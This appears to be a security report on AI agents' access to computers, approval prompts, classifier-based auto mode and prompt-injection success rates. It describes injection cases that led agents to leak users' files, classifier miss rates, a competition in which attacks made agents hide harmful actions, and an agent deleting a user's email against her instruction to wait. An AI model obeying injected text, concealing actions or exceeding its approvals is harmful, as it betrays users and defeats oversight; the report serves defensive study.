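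A tool's description is also only the site's claim about what its code does. A tool described as adding an item to the basket could place the order. Chrome's design, as Parker explains it, separates tool calls that read from those that write and checks that each suits the task. When the page supplies the tools, the browser may have little except the site's description to tell it which calls read and which write. It would be safer for the host to treat these descriptions like any other text on the page, and to require confirmation for a purchase or a message however the site has labelled the tool.

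### Few files, many accounts

Browser agents have much less access to the user's disk than editor or terminal agents do. OpenAI's extension can't upload a file from the computer until the user turns on an extra setting in Chrome. Claude asks before it downloads a file, and its side panel can work with local files only while the Claude Desktop app is open and connected.

That separation is weaker when the browser agent is part of a larger product. Both extensions can exchange messages with programs on the computer, and developers can connect Claude in Chrome to Claude Code. Text from a web page may then reach an agent that can also run shell commands.

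Restricting the agent's disk access also protects less than it once did, because many people keep their most important documents online. If a laptop folder is synchronised with a cloud storage service, the agent can open the online copy through the service's website.

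## What can a desktop agent do?

A desktop agent can work with local files and with applications that have no website, so it usually has access to more than a browser agent. How much more depends on its design. A screen-control agent views the screen and controls the mouse and keyboard. A folder agent, such as Anthropic's Claude Cowork, works in folders the user has chosen and in connected online accounts. A personal agent, such as OpenClaw, runs all day and receives instructions through a messaging application.

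| Design | Operating-system permissions | Where it runs | What it can reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screen control: Claude's and Codex's computer use | Screen Recording and Accessibility on macOS | The user's own desktop and account | The applications the user approves, with any accounts open in them |
| Folder agent: Claude Cowork | Access to the connected folders | A temporary machine at Anthropic by default; older local tasks run partly in the user's account and partly in a virtual machine | Connected folders, connected online accounts and the web |
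| Personal agent: OpenClaw | Start at login, plus what the user grants, such as commands, files, screen capture or camera | Usually the user's own account; on Windows, inside WSL | Whatever the user has granted, at any hour |

One product can combine these designs. Cowork, for instance, falls back on screen control when it has no better way to do a task.

### Screen control

The host takes a screenshot, the model returns a click or keystrokes, and the host carries them out and takes another screenshot. On macOS, this requires two permissions. Screen Recording lets the program capture the display, and Accessibility, which Apple created for people who can't easily use a mouse or keyboard, lets it click and type. Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer from the CLI* and OpenAI's *Computer Use* both require these permissions.

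Some agents also read the accessibility tree, which describes an application's controls much as it describes a web page's. MacStories' *OpenAI’s New Codex App Has the Best ‘Computer Use’ Feature* credits this for the quality of Codex's screen control. Starry Hope's *Vercel agent-desktop for AI Agents on Mac* describes a free tool that lets Claude Code press a button by its name and role without moving the pointer. The user must grant the Accessibility permission to the terminal application that runs Claude Code, so other programs started from that terminal may gain the same control.

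Vendors add their own approvals for each application. Claude needs the user's approval before it uses an application for the first time in a session, and displays warnings that approving a terminal is equivalent to giving shell access and that Finder can read or write any file. As of June 2026, Claude Code could only view browsers and trading platforms, and could click but not type in terminals and code editors. Codex can't operate terminals or its own window, because this could bypass OpenAI's rules for commands. It also can't log in as an administrator or approve the system's security prompts.

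These limits apply to the agent's own clicks, but one application can open another. Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer in Cowork* gives the example of an email link that may open Chrome even if the user never approved Chrome. Anthropic can stop Claude from seeing the Chrome window but can't stop the link from opening. Since a web address can carry data, an agent approved for a single application may still be able to send data out.

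Screenshots also expose whatever is visible in an approved application. Claude Code hides other applications while it works and leaves its own terminal window out of the screenshots. The user can press Esc to stop it, and the host intercepts that key so that an injected instruction can't use it to dismiss a dialog. This control only works if someone is at the computer. According to OpenAI, Codex has an optional feature that lets it operate applications after the Mac locks, and it installs a plug-in that helps unlock the machine to do so.

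### Why a click is hard to check

Compare two tool calls an agent might make while answering a colleague:

```json
{ "name": "send_message",
  "arguments": { "to": "ana@example.com", "text": "Running late" } }

{ "name": "click",
  "arguments": { "x": 812, "y": 604 } }
```

A host can check a call to a messaging tool with an ordinary rule, such as "ask before sending a message to anyone outside the company", because the tool's name identifies the kind of action and the arguments contain the recipient and the text. A desktop agent's click contains only a position. It might send a message, close the window or delete the conversation, depending on what is at that position when the click lands. The host can't block all clicks without disabling the agent.

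To work out what a click will do, the host has to interpret the screen. It can ask a second model to look at a screenshot, but an attacker may have written some of the text shown there. The host can also learn from the accessibility tree that the control is a button labelled "Send", but the application supplies that label, some buttons have none, and the recipient is shown elsewhere in the window. Keystrokes are no easier to interpret, since Return sends a message in many chat programs and starts a new line in a text editor.

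This is a good reason to use screen control last. Claude first tries a connector (Anthropic's name for a link to a service such as Gmail), then a browser, then the screen. Anthropic chose this order for speed and reliability, but it also lets the host check more calls by name. For screen control, Anthropic relies on approval for each application, a scan for injected instructions, and training Claude to avoid risky operations such as transferring money. It warns that these safeguards are imperfect and advises against giving Claude access to banking or health applications.

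Google added screen control to its Gemini application for Mac in November 2026, at first for paying subscribers in the United States. Appleosophy's *Google’s Gemini App for Mac Can Now Control Desktop Apps* reports that Gemini works in a separate background window with a live preview, and pauses for logins, payments and sensitive actions. The separate window keeps the user's pointer free. Gemini can pause before a payment only if it detects that its next click will make one.

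### Agents that work in chosen folders

According to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview*, Cowork now runs its model loop and any code by default in a temporary sandbox on Anthropic's servers. Anthropic destroys the sandbox when the session ends. Requests for local files go through the Claude Desktop application, which checks them against the user's permissions and allows access only to connected folders. When the application is closed, the session can't reach the user's computer.

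On Pro and Max plans, tasks that users started on their own computers before 6 October 2026 still run there. The model loop for these tasks runs directly on the computer and handles files, web pages and local tool servers, while shell commands run in a Linux virtual machine.

An injected instruction in a cloud session can't simply make the agent search the laptop for SSH keys, as it could with an unsandboxed terminal agent. The login tokens for connectors also never enter the sandbox. However, Anthropic's servers process any local file that Claude opens, and a company's security software on the laptop can't monitor the session.

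The folder limit doesn't restrict what the agent does online. Claude can still read an email from a stranger through one connector and send a message through another. Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork safely* notes that the network limits don't apply to web search, the web fetch tool or tool servers, including Claude in Chrome. The folder limit doesn't apply to screen control either. A user who connects only a folder of invoices but also approves Finder gives the agent a way to open the rest of the disk.

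#### Files leaked from Cowork

Researchers demonstrated a data leak within 48 hours of Cowork's launch in January 2026, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Top 6 Claude Cowork Security Risks to Watch*. When the user had Cowork open a Word document, it followed instructions written in text too small and pale for a person to notice and uploaded the user's financial documents to an attacker's account, with no further action from the user.

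*Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection* (Apostol, 2026) reports that the files left through Anthropic's own Files API, which stores files for developers. The weakness was known in Claude before Cowork inherited it. Permitting the service also permitted access to an attacker's account on it, as with github.com on a coding agent's allowlist. Anthropic acknowledged the risk and was updating the virtual machine to restrict access to files. The folder limit would have protected the financial documents only if they had been in a folder the user hadn't connected.

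In July 2026, the security company Accomplish AI reported that code in Cowork's local virtual machine could escape and reach other files on the Mac. Techzine's *Claude Cowork escapes from virtual machine* says that Anthropic classed the report as "informative" and released no specific patch, though by then new sessions ran in the cloud by default. Accomplish AI estimated that about half a million Mac users who ran Cowork locally had been potentially vulnerable.

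#### Desktop extensions

A desktop extension packages a local tool server so users can install it in Claude Desktop without editing configuration files. Anthropic warns that the extension, like any local server, runs with the user's own permissions. It therefore runs outside both Cowork's virtual machine and its cloud sandbox.

In November 2025, Koi disclosed flaws in three extensions that Anthropic had published, for Chrome, iMessage and Apple Notes. Text on a web page could lead Claude to call one of them in a way that ran an attacker's command on the Mac. Anthropic rated the flaws as high severity and had fixed them before Koi's report. The extensions came from the official directory, so the usual advice to install only verified extensions would not have protected users.

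Companies can switch off desktop extensions and local tool servers on the computers they manage. Cloud sessions can then use only the file tools, which remain limited to the connected folders.

### Personal agents that run continuously

OpenClaw is a free, open-source program that keeps running in the background. It was released in November 2025 under another name. Its installer can register it as a service that starts when the user logs in. The user sends it requests through an application such as WhatsApp or Telegram, and it works with whichever model the user has connected.

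The Windows installer offers three levels of access, described by Shivam (2026), in *AI agents take over PCs built for humans, forcing operating system rethink*:

- Read-only lets the agent see the screen and information about the device.
- Standard adds running commands and editing files, along with speech.
- Full access adds the camera, the computer's location and control of the browser.

Users can set the permission for each capability separately, for example by always allowing location access but allowing screen capture only on request. The names "Read-only" and "Standard" are a little misleading, since "Read-only" can expose a private message on the screen and "Standard" includes a shell. Denying the agent other capabilities may achieve little once it can run commands.

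On Windows, OpenClaw runs inside WSL, but it can still open the user's documents because WSL gives Linux programs access to the Windows drives unless the user changes that setting.

Running all day also changes who can reach the agent. Anyone whose messages it accepts can give it instructions, so it has to check who sent them, and a group chat needs stricter settings than a private one. It can also act on a malicious email while the user is asleep.

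#### Exposed instances and malicious skills

OpenClaw has a control panel that users open in a web browser. Some people made theirs reachable from the internet so they could use it away from home. On 31 January 2026, Censys, a company that scans the internet, counted 21,639 reachable copies. Many of these would still have required a login token, so the count is an upper limit on how many an outsider could have taken over without one. Version 2026.1.29, released on 30 January, fixed a separate flaw (CVE-2026-25253) that could let an attacker take control of the agent after a single click on a malicious link, even if the panel wasn't exposed.

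OpenClaw's public catalogue had a higher share of malicious skills than the catalogues for coding agents. In early February 2026, Koi reported that 341 of the 2,857 skills it examined there were malicious, nearly all from one campaign. That is about one in eight, compared with about one in 630 in the study that Yang and colleagues cite. OpenClaw responded by having new skills scanned for malware.

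#### Larger vendors

The larger companies have since offered some of the same convenience. In March 2026, Anthropic launched Dispatch, which lets people direct Claude on their own computer from elsewhere, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic lets Claude take control of your desktop*. Cowork's scheduled tasks now run in the cloud, even if the computer is off. A scheduled task can't open local files while the desktop application is closed, so it has less to misuse than OpenClaw on a laptop, but it can still use its connectors. Anthropic advises against scheduling tasks that send messages or make purchases.

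### Accidental deletion

TechFinitive's *Should you hand control of your computer to ChatGPT Work?* cites a case in which an agent trying to delete something else deleted the user's home folder, where a Mac keeps all of a person's files. No attacker was involved. An agent confined to one folder could not have made this mistake.

An agent's access to a mailbox is harder to restrict. In February 2026, Summer Yue, who worked on AI alignment at Meta, described how OpenClaw began deleting her email although she had told it to suggest deletions and wait for her approval. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer. By her account, the mailbox was so large that the agent had to condense its conversation to make room, and the instruction to wait was lost. A rule enforced by the host would have survived because it is kept outside the conversation. A mail token without permission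 to delete would also have prevented the deletions.

Cowork requires the user's approval before it permanently deletes a file, even if the user has turned off all other approvals. This requirement would catch an error like the one with the home folder if the agent used its file tools. It offers less protection if the agent overwrites a good spreadsheet with a bad one or clicks "Delete" inside an application. Anthropic recommends a dedicated working folder and backups, which help with an overwritten spreadsheet, whatever caused the damage.

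### Separate accounts in Windows

Desktop systems protect users from each other better than they protect them from their own programs, so Microsoft treats the agent as another user. According to Microsoft's *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025), its Copilot agent runs under a separate account so the system can distinguish the agent's actions from the user's. The agent works in an agent workspace, which has its own desktop and a limited view of the user's desktop.

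The agent account starts with few permissions. Windows Latest's *Microsoft confirms Windows 11 will ask for consent* (2025) explains that an agent must ask before it opens the user's Desktop, Documents, Downloads, Music, Pictures and Videos folders. The user can choose "Always allow", "Ask every time" or "Never allow" for each agent, but the choice applies to all six folders at once. Someone who wants help with one document must therefore also give the agent access to their photographs and downloads. SSH keys are normally stored outside these folders, so this consent would not expose them.

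Microsoft also has an on-device registry where agents can find tool servers registered with Windows, and users can manage these servers in Settings. Microsoft plans to run them in containment under a separate agent account, according to Shivam, with no access to the user's files, logins or open applications unless somebody grants it. This would correct the main weakness of ordinary local servers, but it would not cover servers that an agent starts from its own configuration file instead of through the registry.

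Most people don't have these protections yet. Microsoft introduced them in preview builds in late 2025 as an experimental feature that is off by default. Only an administrator can turn it on, and it then applies to everyone who uses the computer, according to *Enable or Disable Experimental Agentic Features in Windows 11*. In October 2026, Shivam described the agent accounts and contained servers as still under development. A user who starts Claude Code or OpenClaw in the ordinary way runs it under their own account.

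### Narrower permissions on macOS

Apple has kept agents in the user's account and is narrowing what each program may do there. Apple's broadest permission, Full Disk Access, gives a program access to all files on the Mac, including mail, messages and browsing history. Apple meant it for backup software, and a program can't give it to itself, but a user may grant it without realising how much it covers.

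In September 2026, Meta disputed a claim by the columnist Jason Aten that its agent Muse had read his private messages without permission. Meta said Muse can read messages only if the user has enabled both Full Disk Access and a Messages connector. Aten said he hadn't enabled Full Disk Access, according to The Straits Times' *Apple says it will flag AI requests for Mac data*. He also said he had declined the connector and later found it switched on. In *Apple Says It Will Further Lock Down MacOS*, Heer (2026) found the circumstances still unclear, and nobody has publicly established what happened.

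Under macOS 27.2, one setting lets an application control other applications, read and send email, monitor the keyboard and record the screen. Apple announced on 2 October that it would add controls, and released them to developers on 16 November in the second beta of macOS 27.3. International Business Times' *Apple Tightens Mac Security in macOS 27.3 to Rein In AI Agents* reports that Apple is splitting the setting into Accessibility, for assistive technology, and "System & App Protection Override", for automation. Under the override setting, a user can let an agent control Mail but not Messages.

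For each application, the user can require the agent to ask for permission every time or can always allow it (Mynavi News' *Apple、フルディスクアクセスなどMacの権限設定を細分化 AIエージェント普及で* (2026)). Some programs that would have asked for access to the whole disk can now get access to particular folders instead. The menu bar shows an indicator while one application controls another. Early testers complained that they couldn't dismiss it, even for trusted tools that arrange windows, according to Help Net Security's *Apple splits Mac app permissions fearing overreaching AI agents* (2026). If the indicator is nearly always on, people will probably stop noticing it.

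These changes let macOS restrict which applications an agent may control, a decision previously left to the agent's vendor. macOS doesn't interpret individual clicks, so an agent with access to Mail can still send the wrong message. The changes also apply only to new requests, so a Mac owner who gave an agent Full Disk Access last spring has to withdraw it in System Settings. Public release was expected in December 2026.

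### Phones

On iPhones and iPads, one application can't read another's data by default, so an agent like OpenClaw could not work there as it does on a laptop. Android also isolates applications from each other, but a user can grant one of them the accessibility permission, which lets it read the screen and press buttons in the others. Both systems have had these protections for many years.

They don't cover a phone used as a remote control. If a user can direct a desktop agent from a messaging app, a thief with the user's unlocked phone may be able to ask the agent for files that were never on the phone.

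## Do approval prompts keep the user in charge?

Approval prompts let users stop an action, but Claude Code users approve 97% of the prompts they see, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Some vendors therefore let a classifier make most of these decisions. In Anthropic's tests, the classifier caught far more dangerous commands than people did, though it missed some.

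### Who decides, and when

Hosts have five main ways to decide whether a tool call may go ahead, and many products let the user switch between several of them.

| Mode | What happens | Examples of products that start this way |
|---|---|---|
| Ask every time | The host waits for the user before each edit or command | Gemini CLI (2025); Claude Code when a script starts it |
| Allow listed actions | Actions on a list go ahead, and the host asks about the rest | Copilot CLI, for actions it recognises as read-only |
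| Accept edits | The agent edits project files freely, and the host asks about riskier commands | Copilot in VS Code |
| Let a classifier decide | A model approves or blocks most actions | Claude Code in interactive sessions; Claude in Chrome; Cursor, for commands its sandbox can't hold |
| Ask nothing | The agent acts without approval | Pull-request agents, until a person reviews the result |

Editor agents usually edit project files freely and ask before running some commands. Terminal agents differ widely. Browser and desktop agents typically ask before they use a new site or application, then work within it, and some ask again before a purchase.

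By default, Claude Code used to require the user's approval for every file edit and shell command, as Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes. On 14 August 2026, Anthropic began starting new sessions on three of its plans in auto mode, in which a classifier decides what to allow. By 12 November, auto mode was the default for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*. Scripted sessions, and programs built with Anthropic's agent development kit, still begin in manual mode.

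The name of a permission setting can be misleading. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tested five agents from Anthropic and OpenAI in May and June 2026. Claude's chatbot, when set to "Needs approval", created an email draft without asking and explained that it had inferred permission from the request. The only other settings were "Always allow" and "Blocked", so users couldn't require it to ask every time. ChatGPT's chat mode asked about every action its permission settings covered, but ChatGPT's agent mode, which operated a remote browser, had no such settings and opened Gmail without asking.

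An approval prompt also has to come before the action. *GhostApproval*, a July 2026 report by the cloud security company Wiz, found that Windsurf saved the agent's changes to disk before its Accept and Reject buttons appeared. Amazon Q Developer, a coding assistant, offered only an Undo button afterwards. Undo is good enough for a badly worded code comment, but it helps much less if another program has already acted on the changed file or an attacker has already used it to gain access.

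### What users do with the prompts

Most prompts concern safe, routine commands that a careful reader would approve too, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. Anthropic contrasts the 97% approval rate with users' response to plans, which they reject 39% of the time. That comparison is loose, since people reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety, such as preferring another design.

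Users also remove many prompts, so the 97% describes only those that were left. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without asking. Many of these rules covered everything run through Python or Node, which Anthropic considers practically equivalent to allowing any command. 62% of users had either used the mode that skips permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command, and 25% of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

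According to jc-aiwiki's summary of a February 2026 Anthropic study, the rate of fully automatic approval was 20% among users with fewer than 50 sessions and over 40% among those with at least 750. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, about 9% of the time compared with 5%. They seem to have replaced approving each step with watching the agent and stepping in. Watching works when an agent goes wrong gradually, but a person can't step in fast enough to stop a command that deletes a folder in a fraction of a second.

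The data covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, according to The Greek Courier's repost of the study, *measuring ai agent autonomy in practice* (2026). At the time, Claude Code still required approval for every action by default, so part of the rise may reflect people changing the setting to suit them. Those who reach 750 sessions may also have been more trusting from the start.

#### Independent surveys

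*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026. About half said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. Of these, 61% often approved at least one type of action without a close look, compared with 67% of the other developers, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Developers were least likely to often approve requests to read secrets without a close look (21%) and most likely to do so for access to the internet, outside services or connected tools (36%).

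Among developers who had heard of at least one security or privacy problem with agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who had heard of none. Wu and colleagues suggest that heavy users may both hear of more incidents and approve more, but the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers who inspected diffs were more careful about four types of action, including destructive commands, perhaps because a diff gives them something concrete to check.

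Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. They could choose more than one answer:

- 47.7% said they read requests carefully;
- 33.6% skimmed them;
- 31.8% checked the name of the file;
- 20.6% approved by default;
- 33.6% had become less careful over time.

Many users reviewed requests selectively, and 76.6% looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. One interviewee complained that reviewing everything defeats the purpose of a faster tool, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

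Both surveys recruited volunteers, partly through social media, and relied on self-reports. People probably overstate how carefully they read, so the problem may be worse than the results show.

### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue is the loss of attention that comes from answering many similar prompts. Anthropic measured it with 1,053 paid testers in a coding exercise. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of these commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

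Fatigue explains only part of the problem, because more than four in five testers approved the command even when they had seen few prompts. They were in a test environment with somebody else's code, and may have felt that nothing was at stake. A developer with a production database open might be more careful. Anthropic also published the study to justify a change to its own product. The decline within a session is harder to attribute to low stakes, though, since the testers had equally little to lose at the start and the end.

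Showing users fewer prompts does not always lead to better decisions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, such as booking a ride to the airport. Seven of the actions, such as reading recent bank transactions, went beyond what the user had asked for. One group reviewed every action, and another reviewed only those that a model had flagged. A third group first set rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each.

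| Who decided | Prompts per person | Unrequested actions that went ahead |
|---|---|---|
| The user, every time | 18.0 | 40% |
| A model, which passed doubtful actions to the user | 10.0 | 46% |
| The user's own rules | 10.9 | 60% |

The people who wrote rules chose "ask" for 114 of the 140, which postponed most decisions. They then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. Yan added people to this group after random assignment had ended, and its difference from the model group was not reliable after statistical correction. None of the participants had anything real at risk.

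In the second group, the model flagged all seven unrequested actions, and people approved nearly half of them anyway. A classifier that only warns the user still depends on the user's attention, unlike one that blocks the action.

### How a classifier approves an action

Claude Code's auto mode can block actions. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reading files and editing them inside the project normally go ahead without a check. Most other actions, including shell commands, go through up to two stages. The first makes a quick yes-or-no decision and leans towards blocking. If it decides to block, the second reasons about the same material before making the final decision.

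The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that they can't persuade the classifier to approve a bad action. It also removes the results of earlier tool calls, because an attacker's text would usually be there. For example, an issue might contain instructions to send a file of keys to an outside address. The classifier doesn't receive the issue, but it can block the resulting command because the command sends keys to an address the user never mentioned. Without the tool results, however, the classifier can't trace where a detail came from. If the agent cancels job 123, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up that number or made it up.

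A separate check scans tool results for injected instructions and, if it finds any, adds a warning before the agent reads the results. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. If no user is present, it stops.

The classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's employees. The table gives the published miss rates for risky actions and, for each rate, the chance that at least one of ten risky actions would get through if misses are independent.

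| Test | Share missed | Chance that at least one of ten gets through |
|---|---|---|
| 52 real cases of an agent exceeding its instructions | 17% | 84% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | 5.7% | 44% |
| Dangerous commands shown to the 1,053 testers | 11% | 69% |
| Attacks designed by Apollo Research, a safety company, after improvements | 7% | 52% |

Out of 100 risky actions, a classifier with a 17% miss rate lets 17 through on average. Even with a 5.7% miss rate, the chance of stopping all 100 is about 0.3%. The 17% figure comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. Misses also may not be independent, because an attacker who finds one action the classifier allows can repeat it.

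In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but was wrong about what the user had agreed to. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" has not clearly agreed to let the agent overwrite the branch's history. More training on dangerous commands might not correct these errors.

The classifier still did much better than the testers, stopping 800 commands that they approved, while they stopped only 6 that it let through. Anthropic examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users had chosen their own mode and a model graded the harm, so the comparison can't show that auto mode caused the difference.

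Anthropic's engineers were more cautious in their earlier article. They called auto mode arguably a step back for anyone who carefully reviews every action, and said it should not replace that review on critical infrastructure. The later results are consistent with this, since they compare the classifier with typical users. The surveys suggest that few people review every action carefully, but those who do may lose protection under the new default.

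According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn*, the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, argued in July 2026 that letting an agent judge which commands are safe gives attackers a new target, because they can deceive the model instead of the person. The article includes no reply from Anthropic or OpenAI. In its August announcement, Anthropic acknowledged that auto mode "does not eliminate risk" and still recommended that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

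### What trust dialogs tell the user

Accepting a trust dialog approves a whole project rather than a single action. In May 2026, the security company Adversa AI compared the dialogs of four terminal agents. In all four, "yes" was the default and let the agent start any tool servers listed in the project's files. These servers start with the developer's rights before the model has done anything, so pressing Enter once is enough to start a malicious project's server.

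| Product | What the dialog told the user |
|---|---|
| Claude Code | Asked whether the user had created the project or trusted it |
| Gemini CLI | Listed the tool servers by name |
| Cursor CLI | Mentioned MCP in general terms |
| Copilot CLI | Asked for trust without mentioning MCP |

According to Help Net Security's *One keypress is all it takes to compromise four AI coding tools*, an earlier version of Claude Code's dialog warned that the project could run code through MCP and let the user trust the folder with MCP turned off. Anthropic removed that option. Gemini CLI's list of servers gives a careful reader the most information, but the author of a malicious project chooses the servers' names and can call one "linter".

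The dialog never appears when Claude Code runs unattended, because there is no terminal to show it in. Adversa AI's *TrustFall* notes that Anthropic's official GitHub action runs Claude Code this way. If a workflow runs it on an outsider's pull request, files in that pull request can start a server with access to the runner's secrets. According to SecurityWeek, the researchers advise running Claude Code unattended only on branches whose commits somebody has already reviewed.

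Anthropic declined the report, holding that a user who trusts a folder has consented to everything in it, including the tool servers. Adversa AI accepts that boundary but disputes whether the dialog tells developers enough about what they are agreeing to.

### Who is responsible for a yes?

The same disagreement came up in July 2026 over prompts for single edits. Wiz reported that six coding tools could ask the user to approve a change to one file and then change another. This happened when the first file, part of a malicious project, was really a link to a sensitive file elsewhere on the computer. Adversa AI had published a similar finding in May. The Hacker News found no sign that anyone had used the technique in a real attack.

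| Product | Response by 8 July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Amazon Q Developer, Cursor, Google Antigravity | Fixed |
| Augment, Windsurf | Acknowledged the report; no fix yet |
| Claude Code | Anthropic rejected the report, but current versions warn about such links |

In Wiz's test of Claude Code, the agent had identified the file in its reasoning as a configuration file for the user's shell, but the approval prompt named only the harmless-looking file. Anthropic replied that the case was outside its threat model because the user had trusted the folder and then approved the edit.

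Anthropic later told Wiz that it had added the warning about links in version 2.1.32, on 5 February, nine days before Wiz's report. But Wiz lists the later version 2.1.42 as affected, and neither company has explained the discrepancy.

Anthropic's position has a good argument behind it. A developer who opens a project intends to build and run it. A malicious project can already do damage through its build scripts or tests, so hiding a link gives the project's author little extra power. The developer also knows where the project came from, which the agent may be unable to check. If vendors were responsible for every deception a trusted project might contain, their duty would have no clear limit.

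Wiz argues that people can consent only to what they have been shown. In its test, the user agreed to edit a settings file, but not to change their shell's configuration. Only the vendor could correct the prompt, with a fairly simple change that finds out where the link leads and displays that location. Trusting the folder doesn't by itself establish consent to the edit, because Claude Code still asked about it, and that question would be pointless if the user had already agreed to everything.

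The usage data counts against Anthropic's claim that approval shows a decision. Its own testers approved 86% of dangerous commands that the prompt openly displayed, and in August Anthropic argued that manual review can become habitual. Anthropic can't easily maintain both that users click through prompts by reflex and that a click transfers responsibility to them. The studies did not measure how people answer trust dialogs. Users may give those more thought because they appear much less often.

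The data also shows that an accurate prompt can achieve little, because many people would have approved the edit even if the prompt had named the right file. The correction would mainly help those who read prompts, such as the 31.8% in the survey by Salerno and colleagues who check the file name. A false name harms these users most, because they check the prompt as they are supposed to and are misled by it.

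Wiz has the better case about what the product should do, though Anthropic can reasonably decide which reports it counts as vulnerabilities. Even a careful user has no control when the prompt names the wrong file. Wiz also recommends flagging any write outside the project. A host that blocked such writes by default would protect users who don't read the prompt.

### Settings that an organisation enforces

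A company can take some of these decisions away from individual developers. Claude Code supports managed settings, which administrators distribute to the company's computers and which neither a developer nor a project's files can override. Administrators can use them to:

- choose the mode in which sessions start, or turn auto mode off;
- stop a project from approving its own tool servers;
- add actions that the classifier must never approve, even if a developer asks for them.

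These settings address the weaknesses that come from relying on one person's attention. A user can't start a forbidden server by pressing Enter at a trust dialog, or allow a forbidden action because they are tired of prompts. Administrators can also forbid actions outright, which Yan's participants rarely did (only 16 of their 140 rules were "never").

Central settings can standardise looser rules as well as stricter ones. The company Garner Health used them to make auto mode the default for all 550 employees. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the earlier default. Garner's employees therefore have fewer chances to notice a mistake while the agent works.

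A fixed rule also allows a permitted action even when it doesn't suit the task. A company that lets its agents push code to its own repositories still needs a classifier or a person to catch unwanted pushes.

Few companies seem to use the stricter options, though the evidence for this is one security vendor's impression rather than a count. Alex Polyakov, chief technology officer of Adversa AI, told Help Net Security that his company had rarely seen secure managed settings and that the configuration details are hard to understand.

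Hightower (2026), who writes about engineering with AI agents, points out that a company control such as "the developer approves each action" lapsed on the day auto mode became the default. A company that has promised this control to an auditor or a customer has to enforce manual mode centrally or change the promise. If it enforces manual mode, it can show that developers received the prompts, but the approval data gives little reason to believe they read them. Logs of what the agent did would be better evidence, but only 20% of the developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues recorded or audited their agents' actions.

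## How often do attacks succeed in each category?

In Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 5, a model it released in July 2026, attackers succeeded in 0.56% of attempts in coding, 0.54% in screen control and 3.70% in a browser. With extra safeguards, all three rates fell to 0.25% or less. Across other models and tests, success rates range from zero to more than 50%.

These figures are attack success rates, the share of attempts in which the agent did what the attacker wanted. Some tests instead measure the share of scenarios in which at least one of many attempts worked, which usually gives a much higher number.

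None of these tests treats the five categories separately. Coding results have to stand in for editor, terminal and pull-request agents, and agents that control the screen are only one kind of desktop agent. Many tests also include "tool use", which is closest to a chat assistant with connected tool servers.

### The Gray Swan competition

The best public comparison between settings comes from a competition held by Gray Swan, a company that sells security testing for AI. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report that 464 people competing for $40,000 in prizes made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times.

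Each of the 41 scenarios began partway through an agent's task. The contestant wrote one piece of outside text, such as an email, a code comment or part of a web page, to try to make the agent take a particular harmful action. In one scenario, a user asked which emails were urgent, and the contestant's marketing email had to make the agent mark a message about a contract deadline as read. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent also concealed the action in its final answer.

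Attackers succeeded in 4.82% of attempts in tool use, 3.13% in screen control and 2.51% in coding. The coding figure may be low partly because Gray Swan based the scenarios on transcripts of real coding agents, which Dziemian and colleagues suggest resemble the material developers use in safety training.

Attack success rates varied more by model than by setting. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest rate, 0.5%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro the highest, 8.5%, which rose to 16.2% in screen control. Contestants successfully attacked Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 scenarios counted in the results, and Opus 4.5 in 13. More capable models were not reliably safer. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 scored about the same on a hard science test, but Kimi K2's attack success rate was lower, at 4.8%.

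Because of the concealment rule, these rates understate the danger to users. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but concealed it only about half the time. Disclosing the action afterwards does little to help a user whose file has already been sent to a stranger.

Other rules pushed the rates up. Contestants could see the conversation so far and knew which action they had to cause, whereas a real attacker would usually have to guess. Gray Swan asked vendors to switch off their filters, and it ran most models without extended thinking, the step-by-step reasoning a model can do before it answers. Dziemian and colleagues therefore describe the results as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. They did not test multi-turn attacks.

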